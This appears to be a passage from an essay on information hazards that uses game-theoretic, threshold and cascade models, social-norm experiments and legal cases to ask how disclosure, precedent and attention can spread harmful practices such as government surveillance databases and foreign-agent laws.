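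Published detail is also a poor guide to what attackers do. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), attackers never use many of the flaws that have public exploits, and many attacks rely on unpublished code. Something other than published code must therefore influence attackers. It could be attention, but it could also be the number of computers that run the faulty program or the value of what is on them. Attention probably accounts for part of the rise after disclosure, but these studies do not show how much.

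Attackers seem to be getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23 per cent of the flaws, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier, so the official announcement probably did not prompt the first attack.

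The security firm Rapid7 reports much shorter times, with a median that fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *Exploitation timelines dropped, vulnerabilities surged in 2025* (2026). Rapid7 measured how long a flaw took to enter the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws, which is more selective. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those 61 were in the government's catalogue. The two sets of figures are not comparable, but both medians fell by at least a third.

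Publicity about a whole class of flaws seems to have had less effect, perhaps because it doesn't narrow an attacker's search by much. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and warned that attackers could use AI to find flaws and hijack systems. VulnCheck identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with the help of AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. This is close to the general rate of 1.4 per cent, which VulnCheck calculates by dividing the number of newly exploited flaws by the number published in the same period. Many of the AI-discovered flaws are recent, so attackers may still exploit them.

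### Suppression that backfires

Trying to stop people discussing a dangerous subject can draw attention to it. Silence can give a secret away, as it did to Flerov, and Bostrom adds that secrets are alluring in themselves. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls it "rather dull", yet it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how well the book would have sold without the ban. People also remember *Spycatcher* because the ban failed, and they are less likely to know of books that were banned successfully.

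On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram for users in mainland China. In a sample of posts tagged with a mainland location, the number of people posting each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400. The ban worked in the narrow sense that it did not make Instagram more popular.

The people who stayed on Instagram, however, needed software that could get round the block. VPN Express, one such program, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The same software gave access to every other site the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts on the mainland increased by more than 600 per cent that day. Most of the new users followed entertainers or athletes, but by their second day they were discussing Hong Kong politics about as much as established users did. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including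 those on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, also attracted more readers, although the page counts cover readers worldwide.

The protests alone are unlikely to explain this. They had begun three days earlier without a comparable rise in Twitter use, and there was no such rise in Hong Kong itself. The effect also seems to have lasted. Among the Chinese-language Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict.

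The Instagram ban differed from the *Spycatcher* case because users already knew that Instagram was valuable. The ban gave them a reason to acquire a tool, which led them to things they had not been looking for. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that a crisis can have a similar effect. Removing a popular account of a dangerous system may therefore reduce the number of people who read about it but still send the most determined readers to places where they will find worse material.

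The Chinese case doesn't show that suppression usually fails. The block was sudden, Instagram had no good local substitute, and the government did not punish people for evading it. To get rid of Google, the government slowed the service for years before blocking it completely, which gave users time to leave gradually.

### Whether public information can do further harm

Bostrom thinks that drawing attention to dangerous information can do harm even when the information is already public, though people who write about dangerous subjects often use that as a defense. In the search model, all 1,000 options were public from the beginning, yet the list still made the search far shorter.

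There is experimental evidence that people may not use information just because they have access to it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet, but access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. When the experimenters also temporarily encouraged them to look for it, they began to do so and continued after the encouragement ended. Someone planning an attack would presumably need less encouragement than these ordinary citizens reading the news, but the result suggests that drawing attention to information can have lasting effects even when the information was already available.

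Some software flaws also remain public for years before anyone is known to attack them. Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 55 had been public for more than four years when the first evidence of an attack emerged. Some may have been attacked earlier without anyone noticing. Even so, a fact's being public for years is weak evidence that everyone who might misuse it has already considered it.

The objection is right in some cases. If the likely adversaries already have the list, another article adds nothing, and if a subject has been on every front page for a month, one more mention will hardly make it more prominent. Someone who says "it's already public" may well mean this, but that is a claim about what particular people have noticed, and supporting it requires evidence about those people, not just the fact that a document is in a library or on a website.

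A better reply is that defenders also need their attention drawn to threats. The average secret attack lasted 312 days, during which the computers' owners did not know about the flaw the attackers were using. The WMD Commission found that American intelligence had devoted too few resources to al-Qaeda, and a counterterrorism official told it that analysts had "entirely missed" the scale of the group's main biological weapons project. Public warnings may have encouraged al-Zawahiri, but withholding them would not have helped the people whose job was to find him.

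If disclosing a secret flaw multiplies attacks by *m*, it reduces the number of successful attacks only if repairs cut the success rate to less than 1/*m* of what it was. Suppose attackers use the flaw 10 times a month and succeed 90 per cent of the time, so that there are 9 successful attacks. If there are 1,000 attempts a month after disclosure, the success rate must fall below 0.9 per cent. This rough calculation treats all attacks as equally harmful, which biases it against disclosure, since secret attacks tend to be aimed at carefully chosen victims. It also covers only one month. A burst of attacks that ends when everyone has repaired their computers may do less damage than a secret campaign that continues for years.

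Researchers disagree about whether defenders meet this test in practice. Bilge and Dumitras describe one study that found disclosure improves security and another that found no strong evidence of this. Defenders are often slow, and *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* found that for 33 of the 45 flaws it examined in detail, a public exploit was available a median of 22 days before the first published rule for detecting its use. Governments are trying to speed up the response. American guidance now recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws within three days, which depends on somebody having announced them.

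When a software flaw is announced, millions of people can protect themselves by installing a repair. News of a government database may alert judges and campaigners who can stop their own government from building one, if the country has independent courts and a free press. But where the government has silenced such people, only the government may be able to act on the news. Attention is therefore most likely to help the wrong side in the case that worried Bostrom, where a pernicious government learns of the database and its citizens have no way to resist a copy.

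## Norm hazard: how true information can shift a group to a worse norm

Bostrom uses driving sides to illustrate how shared expectations hold a norm in place. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France. Neither side is better, but a driver who ignored the local habit would soon crash. He thinks motorists might have settled on one side even without a law, since each wants to do what the others do.

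Other norms also depend on expectations. Bostrom even counts money as a norm, because its usefulness depends on what people expect of each other. Some norms are much better to live under than others. Where most officials take bribes, someone who refuses to pay may wait years for a permit that a neighbour got in a day. True information can make this corruption worse. If a newspaper accurately reports that half of the tax inspectors take bribes, some readers will stop paying their taxes honestly, and the next accurate report will be more alarming.

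Each of these arrangements is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. A norm hazard is the risk that information will move a group to a worse equilibrium. Bostrom mentions a conservative argument that follows from this, that a policy which does some harm in itself may be worth keeping if it protects a norm that prevents something worse. By this argument, a government might give up a database that would be useful and harmless at home, but doing so helps only if its restraint affects whether other governments hold back.

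### Why restraint and abuse can both be stable

Suppose two neighbouring governments each value a database of their own citizens at 3. A government that builds one faces censure from courts, allies and newspapers. The censure lowers its payoff by 5 if its neighbour has no database, but by only 1 if the neighbour has one too. The table shows one government's payoff.

| | Neighbour refrains | Neighbour builds |
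|---|---|---|
| This government refrains | 0 | 0 |
| This government builds | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

A government would lose 2 by building a database when the other has none, or by dismantling its own when the other keeps one. Restraint and surveillance are therefore both stable, and the governments' preferences are the same in both cases.

Let *q* be the probability that the neighbour builds. Building has an expected payoff of 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2, which is positive when *q* is above one half. A government that puts the probability at 0.1 expects to lose 1.6 by building, so it refrains. Once it sees a working database across the border, *q* is 1 and it builds. A rumour that raised its estimate to 0.6 would also lead it to build, and the neighbour might then follow that precedent, making the rumour true.

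This helps explain why a government with bad intentions would wait for someone else's example. If the loss from censure were only 2 for a lone builder, the government would build anyway. If the loss were still 4 after others had built, it would never build. The precedent's effect on censure matters only to governments that want a database and fear the reaction. Norm hazard is therefore not much of a concern with a completely ruthless government, though such a government may still learn from the precedent that the system works.

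Widespread bribery leaves nearly everyone worse off, including many of the people who pay bribes. In this game, however, the two governments each gain 2 by moving from restraint to surveillance, and the loss falls on their citizens, who have no move. This makes the worse norm harder to leave, because only the governments can leave it and they prefer to stay.

### Ten governments with different thresholds

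Real governments differ in how many others must act before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, nobody joins the person who broke the window.

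Suppose there are ten governments. The first will build a database once one other government has one, the second once two others do, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for ten. As long as no database exists anywhere, none of them builds one. Then a country outside the group builds one. The first government follows, which makes two databases, so the second follows as well. Eventually the tenth sees the outside database and nine others, and it builds one too.

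Suppose instead that a new constitutional court makes the least cautious government slightly more careful, raising its threshold from 1 to 2. The average threshold rises from 5.5 to 5.6, and the outside system now has no effect.

| Thresholds of the ten governments | Outside systems | How many of the ten build |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 10 |
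| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 4 |

The same precedent can therefore be harmless or decisive, depending on a detail of one foreign country that the first builder may not know. The fact that a precedent has done no harm so far is also poor evidence that another like it would be safe. In the fourth row, the builder of the second outside system could truthfully say that a similar one had existed for years without being copied, and all ten governments would then copy it.

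Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what a group does. He thought newspapers would describe his first crowd as radicals and his second as solid citizens watching one "demented troublemaker", though the crowds differ by only one person. Someone who saw all ten governments build databases would probably conclude that the region was full of would-be tyrants, even though one of the ten would not have built a database until the other nine had.

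The model assumes that each government acts as soon as its threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this assumption by making people merely more likely to join as the crowd approached and passed their threshold. With a little of this randomness, a single gap in the thresholds was much less likely to stop a riot, and groups with too few instigators could start rioting spontaneously. Among the ten governments, the more careful one might therefore only delay the spread, and a region with no precedent could still acquire one by accident. But the effects of randomness grew with group size, so they may be weak among ten governments.

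Some experiments suggest that one example is seldom enough to change a norm. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) summarises experiments and simulations in which groups typically switched to a new social convention once 20 to 30 per cent of their members had committed to it. Among ten governments, that would be two or three. But the figure varies with the group's structure, and governments don't give every country equal weight, so one may respond to a neighbour's database while ignoring nine distant ones.

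### The drivers to Glastonbury

In the threshold model, building is easier for a government when others are building too. A government might also copy others because it assumes they know something it doesn't. Bostrom describes information cascades as another way true information can damage norms, using the example of rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival.

Vandals have damaged the road signs at a junction. Each driver has a dim memory of the way, which is correct with probability 2/3, and can see which way the cars in front turned. The first two drivers turn right. The third driver remembers the road going left, but reasons that his own memory is wrong with probability 1/3, while both drivers ahead are wrong with probability only 1/9. He turns right, every later driver reasons the same way, and all of them may end up lost.

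The driver makes the correct choice, but his arithmetic is wrong. Before anyone reaches the junction, the chance that the first two drivers will both be wrong is 1/9, but the third driver already knows that they agreed. Two drivers agree either because both are right (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9) or because both are wrong (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9), so the chance that they are wrong given that they agree is 1/9 ÷ 5/9 = 1/5. He should also count his own memory, which cancels one of the other two and leaves a 1/3 chance that the cars ahead went the wrong way. That is still less than one half, so he should follow them.

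All of this assumes that the second driver would have trusted his own memory if it had conflicted with the first car's turn. The evidence would then be evenly balanced, and a model needs a rule for breaking the tie. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) uses the rule that people follow their own information. In the standard model that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues describe in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), they toss a coin. A second driver who tosses a coin will sometimes copy a mistake, so agreement between the first two cars is weaker evidence that they are right. The chance that both turn the wrong way rises from 1/9 to 2/9, and the chance that they are wrong given that they agree rises from 1/5 to 2/7. If the third driver's memory conflicts with their turn, he should still follow them, but they are right with a probability of only 5/9.

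Bostrom points out that thick fog would have helped. If nobody could see the car in front, about two thirds of the fans would almost certainly arrive, the festival would begin, and the rest could follow the music there. Without the music, clear weather is better for the average driver, because a late arrival who follows the crowd is right with probability 4/5 (or 5/7 with coin tosses) rather than 2/3. The disadvantage of clear weather is that when the drivers go wrong, they all make the same mistake. Similarly, if a third of the world's governments separately made a bad decision about databases, they could learn from the countries that had decided otherwise, which would be impossible if every government had followed the first two.

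A prestigious first mover makes the problem worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second should defer to them, and so should everyone else. A hundred choices may then rest on one person's judgement. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from simply following their elders. Countries have no such rule, so a highly regarded democracy can be the first to build a database, and others may defer to its choice.

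Cascades are fragile, however, because little information supports them. Hundreds of cars may be following the memories of two drivers, and a public announcement no more reliable than one more driver's memory could make people think for themselves again. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that a group can avoid wrong cascades if its members occasionally ignore everyone else and act on their own information. Norms that rest on punishment are much more robust, so it matters why governments are copying a database. If they assume that earlier builders had evidence of its value, an honest audit showing that it caught hardly any criminals might stop the spread. The audit would do much less to deter governments that always wanted a database and were waiting for the censure to weaken.

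### Signs, graffiti and a donation

These models assume that people respond to what others do, and several experiments have tested whether people break rules more readily when they learn that others have. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues ran an experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing more than a ton of fossilised wood a month. Over five weeks, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths and put one of four signs at the start of each path. In total, 2,655 visitors passed through.

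Visitors stole 7.92 per cent of the pieces when they read on a sign that many past visitors had removed wood and changed the forest, and 5.00 per cent when they read that the vast majority had left the wood alone. They stole 5.33 per cent when the sign was a request to leave the wood, and 1.67 per cent when it was a request not to remove it. Both statements about past visitors were true, because fewer than 5 per cent of visitors took anything, but with about a million visitors a year that was still many people.

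The evidence that telling visitors about past thefts encouraged more theft is weaker than it looks. The researchers put out only 240 to 300 pieces for each sign, so the highest and lowest theft rates represent just 19 and 5 stolen pieces. The difference between the two signs about past visitors was not statistically significant, although the theft rate was significantly higher with the sign about thieves than with the other three signs combined. The tests also treated each piece as independent, but one visitor could have taken several.

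The Petrified Forest study also had no path without a sign. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Sign used in a field experiment in Petrified Forest National Park*, reports that visitors took more wood with the sign than with none, but the 2006 paper contains no such comparison. A related study in California did. According to Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs*, 30.9 per cent of hikers left the trail when there was no sign, 18.7 per cent when a sign mentioned that many past visitors had done so, and 5 per cent when a sign asked them not to. Telling hikers about others' bad behaviour therefore worked less well than a plain request, but better than having no sign. The sign about past visitors also mentioned the damage, which may have outweighed any encouragement to leave the trail.

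*The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports six field experiments in the Netherlands on whether seeing one broken rule leads people to break a different one. In each, the researchers arranged a public place so that passers-by could see or hear that others had broken a rule, then compared their behaviour with that of people who found the place in order.

| Rule that others had broken | What the researchers counted | In an orderly setting | In a disorderly setting |
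|---|---|---|---|
| No graffiti | Littering | 33% | 69% |
| No bicycles locked to the fence | Walking through a forbidden gap | 27% | 82% |
| Return your shopping cart | Littering | 30% | 58% |
| No fireworks before New Year's Eve | Littering | 52% | 80% |
| No graffiti | Stealing an envelope with €5 in it | 13% | 27% |
| No litter | Stealing an envelope with €5 in it | 13% | 25% |

Keizer and colleagues explain the results as a conflict between goals. People want to behave properly, but they also want comfort and money, and evidence that others have misbehaved weakens the first goal. If governments responded the same way, a precedent for surveillance could also weaken their restraint about censorship or detention.

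Later studies found much weaker effects. Volker (2017) repeated and extended the work in 84 field experiments on 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods, and found that the effect was smaller than Keizer's group had thought and depended on the neighbourhood. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, left letters with a visible $5 note near mailboxes in Seattle and recorded 2,786 encounters. Graffiti and litter did not make theft more common, but they made people less likely to post the letter. The theft results were the least certain of the original findings, since they compare 9 thieves among 71 people with 16 among 60 and 18 among 72. The difference between the first and last groups falls just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test.

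### News that an opinion is popular

A study of American voters comes closer to the database case because it separates what people want from what they are willing to do in front of others. For *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. They truthfully told some that Donald Trump had won the 2016 election in the metropolitan area and others that Hillary Clinton had won in the county. They then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They promised half of the participants anonymity and suggested to the others that people from their area would see their decision.

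Among those who had read about Clinton's win, 30 per cent accepted in private but only 20 per cent in public. Among those who had read about Trump's, the figures were 31 and 33 per cent. Reading about Trump's win made no detectable difference to what people did in private, but it removed their reluctance to accept in public. It also raised their average estimate of the share of local voters with anti-immigrant views from 42.6 to 50.1 per cent. However, the researchers asked for this estimate after the donation decision, so some participants may have exaggerated it to excuse themselves.

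Every group in the experiment heard something about the election, so the experiment alone can't show whether the Trump news removed a stigma or the Clinton news created one. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, around the 2016 election, suggests that the Trump news removed one. Before the vote, participants who had heard nothing about Trump's growing popularity donated less when a surveyor would know. This gap disappeared when participants learned that he was popular, and it was also absent after he won.

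Bursztyn and colleagues also studied the people who punish donors. They asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave significantly more to a person who had donated publicly in an area Trump had won than to donors in the other three conditions. The researchers' explanation is that a public donation in such an area reveals less about the donor, who might only be trying to fit in.

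The same reasoning could explain why censure would fall from 5 to 1 in the game between two governments. When only one government has a database of its citizens, critics can reasonably take it as a sign of what that government is like. When ten have one, a newcomer may just be following the others. Its critics then learn less from its decision and may condemn it less, even if they dislike databases as much as ever. (A later builder can also cite the precedent in its own defence.)

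True information can destroy bad norms in the same way, which is a reason to be cautious about using norm hazard as an argument against free inquiry. Bursztyn and colleagues cite the economist Timur Kuran's argument that many Soviet citizens opposed their government but believed that others supported it. An honest referendum would have quickly corrected that belief. They also cite evidence that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other white people's support for racial segregation.

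### From individuals to states and firms

Participants in these experiments decided what to do with a flyer, a banknote or a dollar, usually alone and in a few seconds. A government takes months or years to decide on a national database, and lawyers, auditors and opposition politicians may all have a say. The percentages therefore don't show how likely a government is to copy its neighbour. The pattern in the Pittsburgh study might still apply, because government decision-makers also care what others think of them. A minister who privately favours mass surveillance may keep quiet until a respected foreign colleague has introduced it.

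Cascades should be less common among governments than among drivers. The model requires later movers to see what earlier ones did but not what they knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if later movers could see both, the evidence would accumulate and people would eventually settle on the right choice. Governments can send delegations, read audits and ask a database's operators whether it works. They can also choose how much to build, including how many people to cover and how long to keep the files. If each government's doubts affect how much it builds, others can infer those doubts from the design, which prevents a cascade under fairly general conditions. Secret systems are more worrying because if a leak reveals that a respected government has a database but its results remain classified, foreign officials are in much the same position as the third driver.

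Expertise does not seem to prevent the mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information. Employers treat a long gap in an applicant's work record as a sign that other employers have rejected the applicant. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because people ahead of them in the queue had done so.

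A firm that holds back may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, a pressure that the game between two governments left out. Suppose that a firm that holds back loses 1 whenever its rival builds, and that the other payoffs stay the same. Building then becomes the better choice when 4*q* − 2 is greater than −*q*, which happens once *q* is above 0.4 instead of 0.5. Governments that compete for military advantage face the same pressure. In either case, a rival's credible announcement of a plan may be enough to end the restraint before anyone has a working system to copy.

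## How an existing system is used to justify another

A minister who wants a database of every citizen can answer critics by saying that a respected democracy already has one. This argument has three premises.

1. A respected government runs a system of this kind.
2. That government is right to run it.
3. The proposed system is comparable in the respects that matter.

If all three premises are true, the proposed system is also acceptable. Ministers tend to emphasize the first premise and leave the second unstated.

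The first premise is factual and can be out of date. A minister may cite another country's law that the parliament there has already narrowed or that prosecutors rarely use.

The second premise relies on reputation. A respected government's decisions are some evidence of what is right, even though such governments do plenty of things they shouldn't. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) imagines asking someone whether the drug peyote is dangerous. The person knows nothing about drugs, but reasons that Congress banned peyote, that it probably consulted experts, and that it is right most of the time. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. It is a sensible shortcut for busy people, but it is only as reliable as the inquiry behind the original law.

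The third premise is usually where the argument fails. Suppose a database is acceptable because the police need a warrant for every search and an independent auditor reads the logs. A copy that uses the same software without warrants or an auditor lacks what made the original acceptable. The software is also easier to copy than the safeguards. A government can buy it in a year, whereas independent courts may take generations to establish.

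### How judges compare cases

Judges often hear arguments of this form. One lawyer asks the court to follow an earlier decision because the cases are alike. The other tries to distinguish them, which means finding a difference and showing that the earlier court's reasons depended on it. For example, if a court let the police search a car without a warrant because the driver could have driven off, a lawyer can distinguish a case about a house because a house can't be driven away. A difference in the car's color wouldn't matter, because the court's reasons didn't depend on color.

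This method requires knowing the reasons for the earlier decision, and a government that builds a database may never state them clearly. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will infer that the state may photograph people who break traffic laws, and others will infer that it may record anything anyone does in public. Only the broader principle would justify cameras on every street. He adds that people forget the debate about a law while the law remains, so later advocates can claim it had a purpose it never had.

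Written reasons offer only partial protection. A South Carolina court warned in 1823 that future judges would look only at a new principle and "lay aside the guards and qualifications".

Courts sometimes treat the existence of other laws as a reason to adopt the same policy. In *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether maritime law should allow claims for wrongful death, and no statute settled the matter. Every state had passed a wrongful-death statute, and the justices took this as evidence of a general policy that they should follow. A judge asked to approve a database could reason similarly from a list of countries that have one.

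### Four ways a first step leads to another

Bostrom cites Volokh's article beside his remark about legal precedents. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision someone might like makes it materially more likely that others will make a decision that person opposes. He thinks we should ask whether other people are likely to draw a line between the two decisions, not only whether a line can be drawn.

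His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. The table adapts four of his mechanisms to a database that a foreign government might copy.

| Mechanism | Gun registration | A database abroad | Must the audience be sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | The police know which homes to search | Contractors sell a tested design | No |
| Changed attitudes | Owning a gun comes to look like a privilege | Voters or judges infer that such databases are proper | Yes |
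| Small changes | Each new rule seems too minor to fight | The copy seems a small departure from normal practice | No, inattention is enough |
| Political power | Fewer people buy guns, so gun owners have fewer votes | The copy weakens the groups that would resist its expansion | No |

Volokh illustrates the first mechanism with a vote on street cameras. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. Thirty per cent of those who like cameras in some form think that any system costs too much. A proposal for the full system gets 0.7 × 60 = 42 per cent of the vote and fails, while a proposal for basic cameras gets 0.7 × 80 = 56 per cent, which Volokh assumes is enough to pass. Once the cameras are up, adding the other features costs nothing extra in his example, so 60 per cent vote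 to add them, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

Voters in another country would still have to pay for their own cameras. But Volokh also counts early mistakes as a cost, and a later builder can avoid many of them by hiring people who have already made them. This makes copying cheaper even for a government that despises the first builder.

A precedent can also change what people sincerely believe. The US Supreme Court had ruled that the police could record the telephone numbers a person dialled. When Americans later debated tracking internet use, both sides argued about whether it was similar to recording telephone numbers, and few asked whether the ruling had been right. Volokh conjectures that laws influence opinion most when the subject is complicated, people don't already feel strongly about it, and they trust the legal system. A precedent from an admired democracy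 might therefore sway undecided judges and voters abroad, but not committed opponents.

Volokh doesn't claim that these mechanisms always operate. For guns, he finds only the cost-lowering mechanisms fairly plausible, including those that make it legally easier to get a search warrant. He also accepts that a first step can sometimes make the next one less likely.

### Justifications and pretexts

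A precedent persuades if it wins over someone whose agreement the builder needs and who would otherwise have refused. It is a pretext if the builder cites it to justify a decision already made for other reasons. A precedent can be a pretext and also persuade, even in the same speech. For example, a minister who decided on a database years ago may compare it to a foreign one without believing the comparison, and may still convince a hesitant judge.

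*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another study of slippery slopes, points out that actions in law and public policy usually require justification. Ministers who must explain themselves to a parliament or a court need a reason to give, even if it played no part in their decision.

Outsiders can look for signs that a government is using a precedent as a pretext. A government persuaded by the precedent has reason to keep the original system's safeguards, and to reconsider if a court strikes that system down. A government that only wanted an excuse will keep its plan and cite another example. These signs can mislead, because a sincere government may leave out safeguards through carelessness and a cynical one may copy them for show.

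A pretext can do harm even after a minister has made a decision, because the decision still has to survive criticism that can hurt the government. Suppose the government values the database at 3 and would lose 6 from foreign sanctions. If the chance of sanctions is 0.55, the government expects to lose 6 × 0.55 − 3 = 0.3, and the cabinet blocks the plan. If citing a precedent reduces that chance to 0.45, the government expects to gain 0.3 and goes ahead. The precedent can have this effect even if all the foreign critics think the comparison is bad, as long as some of them find it harder to win support for sanctions.

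As with censure in the game between two governments, the precedent changes the outcome only if the decision was already close.

### Experiments on whataboutism

Governments often answer an accusation by accusing the accuser of something similar, a tactic known as whataboutism. It can work even in court. The German admiral Karl Dönitz was charged at Nuremberg with waging unrestricted submarine warfare. His lawyer showed that the US Navy had done the same, and the tribunal did not punish him for it, though it imprisoned him on other charges.

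In August and September 2021, two political scientists tested the tactic on 2,452 American adults. Each participant read two invented news reports set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French election. In the other, a government mistreated refugees in detention centres and planned to deport them. The offending country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In every version, the United States condemned its conduct and promised or threatened to punish it.

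The accused government then declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or pointed to American misconduct. That misconduct was either recent and similar, similar but decades old, or unrelated (the torture of terrorism suspects). Participants also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the charge.

Compared with no comment, pointing to similar American misconduct reduced approval of the US response by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by 10. Pointing to older misconduct reduced them by 13 and 9 points. Mentioning unrelated misconduct reduced approval by 7 points but did not significantly change support for sanctions. Similarity therefore mattered, as it does in the argument from precedent.

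Which country was accused made surprisingly little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the reply and by 22 when Germany did. The results for Turkey were less consistent, perhaps because participants already knew about its part in the Syrian refugee crisis.

The researchers also asked participants why their views differed. About 32 per cent of the fall in approval came from doubt that American criticism reflected a genuine commitment, 12 per cent from doubt that the United States was the right country to police others, and only 5 per cent from a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions about cause and effect and leave half the fall unexplained, but they suggest that whataboutism works mainly by discrediting the critic. A government can benefit from it without convincing anyone that its own conduct is right, which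 is how a pretext could reduce the chance of sanctions.

A second experiment in January 2022, with 3,200 adults, added replies from the American government. In the election story, no reply made a significant difference. In the refugee story, describing the government's wider record of helping refugees recovered 8 points of approval, and admitting fault while saying it had already made improvements recovered 11. Dismissing the charge as a distraction did not help.

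In earlier experiments, small groups of students and other volunteers thought "you do it too" was a more reasonable reply than other personal attacks, but less reasonable than a logical argument. The experiments did not test whether it was better than saying nothing.

The American results apply most directly when the precedent is the critic's own system. If Germany criticises a database and the builder points to one in Canada, that alone doesn't make Germany hypocritical. To show hypocrisy, the builder would have to add that Germany never complained about Canada's. Public support is also only one influence on whether a government imposes sanctions, so a 10-point fall in support in a survey doesn't mean that the chance of sanctions falls by 10 points.

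### Foreign-agent laws in the United States, Russia and Georgia

The United States passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 so that Americans judging political statements would know which foreign power the speaker represented. In 1966 Congress narrowed the definition of a foreign agent and shifted the law's focus from propaganda to lobbying. In broad terms, FARA now covers people who act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and do political or similar work for it in the United States. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or a private person.

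Russia's 2012 law borrowed the phrase "foreign agent" but changed the test. A Russian organisation had to register if it received any foreign money and engaged in "political activity", whether or not it took instructions from the donor. When 73 organisations challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights (Voorhoof 2022, *European Court of Human Rights*), the government argued that FARA's definition was essentially similar (European Court of Human Rights, *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia*). It also told the court that the law did not go beyond general practice in other countries (Legal Dialogue, *Russia defends the law on foreign agents in court in Strasbourg*).

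Critics told the court that FARA, unlike the Russian law, requires evidence that one party directs the other and is aimed at professional lobbyists rather than civil society. The court agreed that the Russian definition was different and said it "apparently" assumed that foreign funding meant foreign control. It objected that nobody could predict what would count as political activity or foreign funding, and that the restrictions were not necessary in a democratic society. It did not condemn the law for the different definition alone, because a parliament may give a term a new meaning if it does so clearly.

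The court's examples of enforcement reveal more than the statute does. Officials treated cleaning river banks and handing out free condoms and syringes as political activity. They counted a hotel's refund of an overpayment as foreign funding because the hotel was in Oslo. When the election monitors of the Golos Association turned down prize money from Norway, a Russian court held that Golos had received it, because refusing it showed "the authority of an owner". That judgment was reviewed at a later court hearing after the ombudsman intervened. By July 2015 the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had found at least 121 court decisions upholding the law's use against organisations and 28 in their favour. At least twenty organisations had stopped some or all of their work.

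Russia then attached more restrictions to the existing label. In 2014 it barred foreign agents from campaigning in elections and from donating to political parties. In 2018 it barred them from nominating prison monitors and from officially checking draft laws for corruption. This looks like a combination of Volokh's mechanisms, because the register made each new restriction easy to apply, each one was a modest addition, and the organisations best placed to object were getting weaker.

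The European Court of Human Rights also condemned the later versions, in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024). One of the cases concerned a man fined about €750 for sharing two reports from an environmental conference without the foreign-agent label. Strasbourg Observers (2025) quotes the court's finding that Russia's legislation had "stood alone in its misrepresentation of the agency relationship". IRIS Merlin reports that the court also saw "the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime" in the law.

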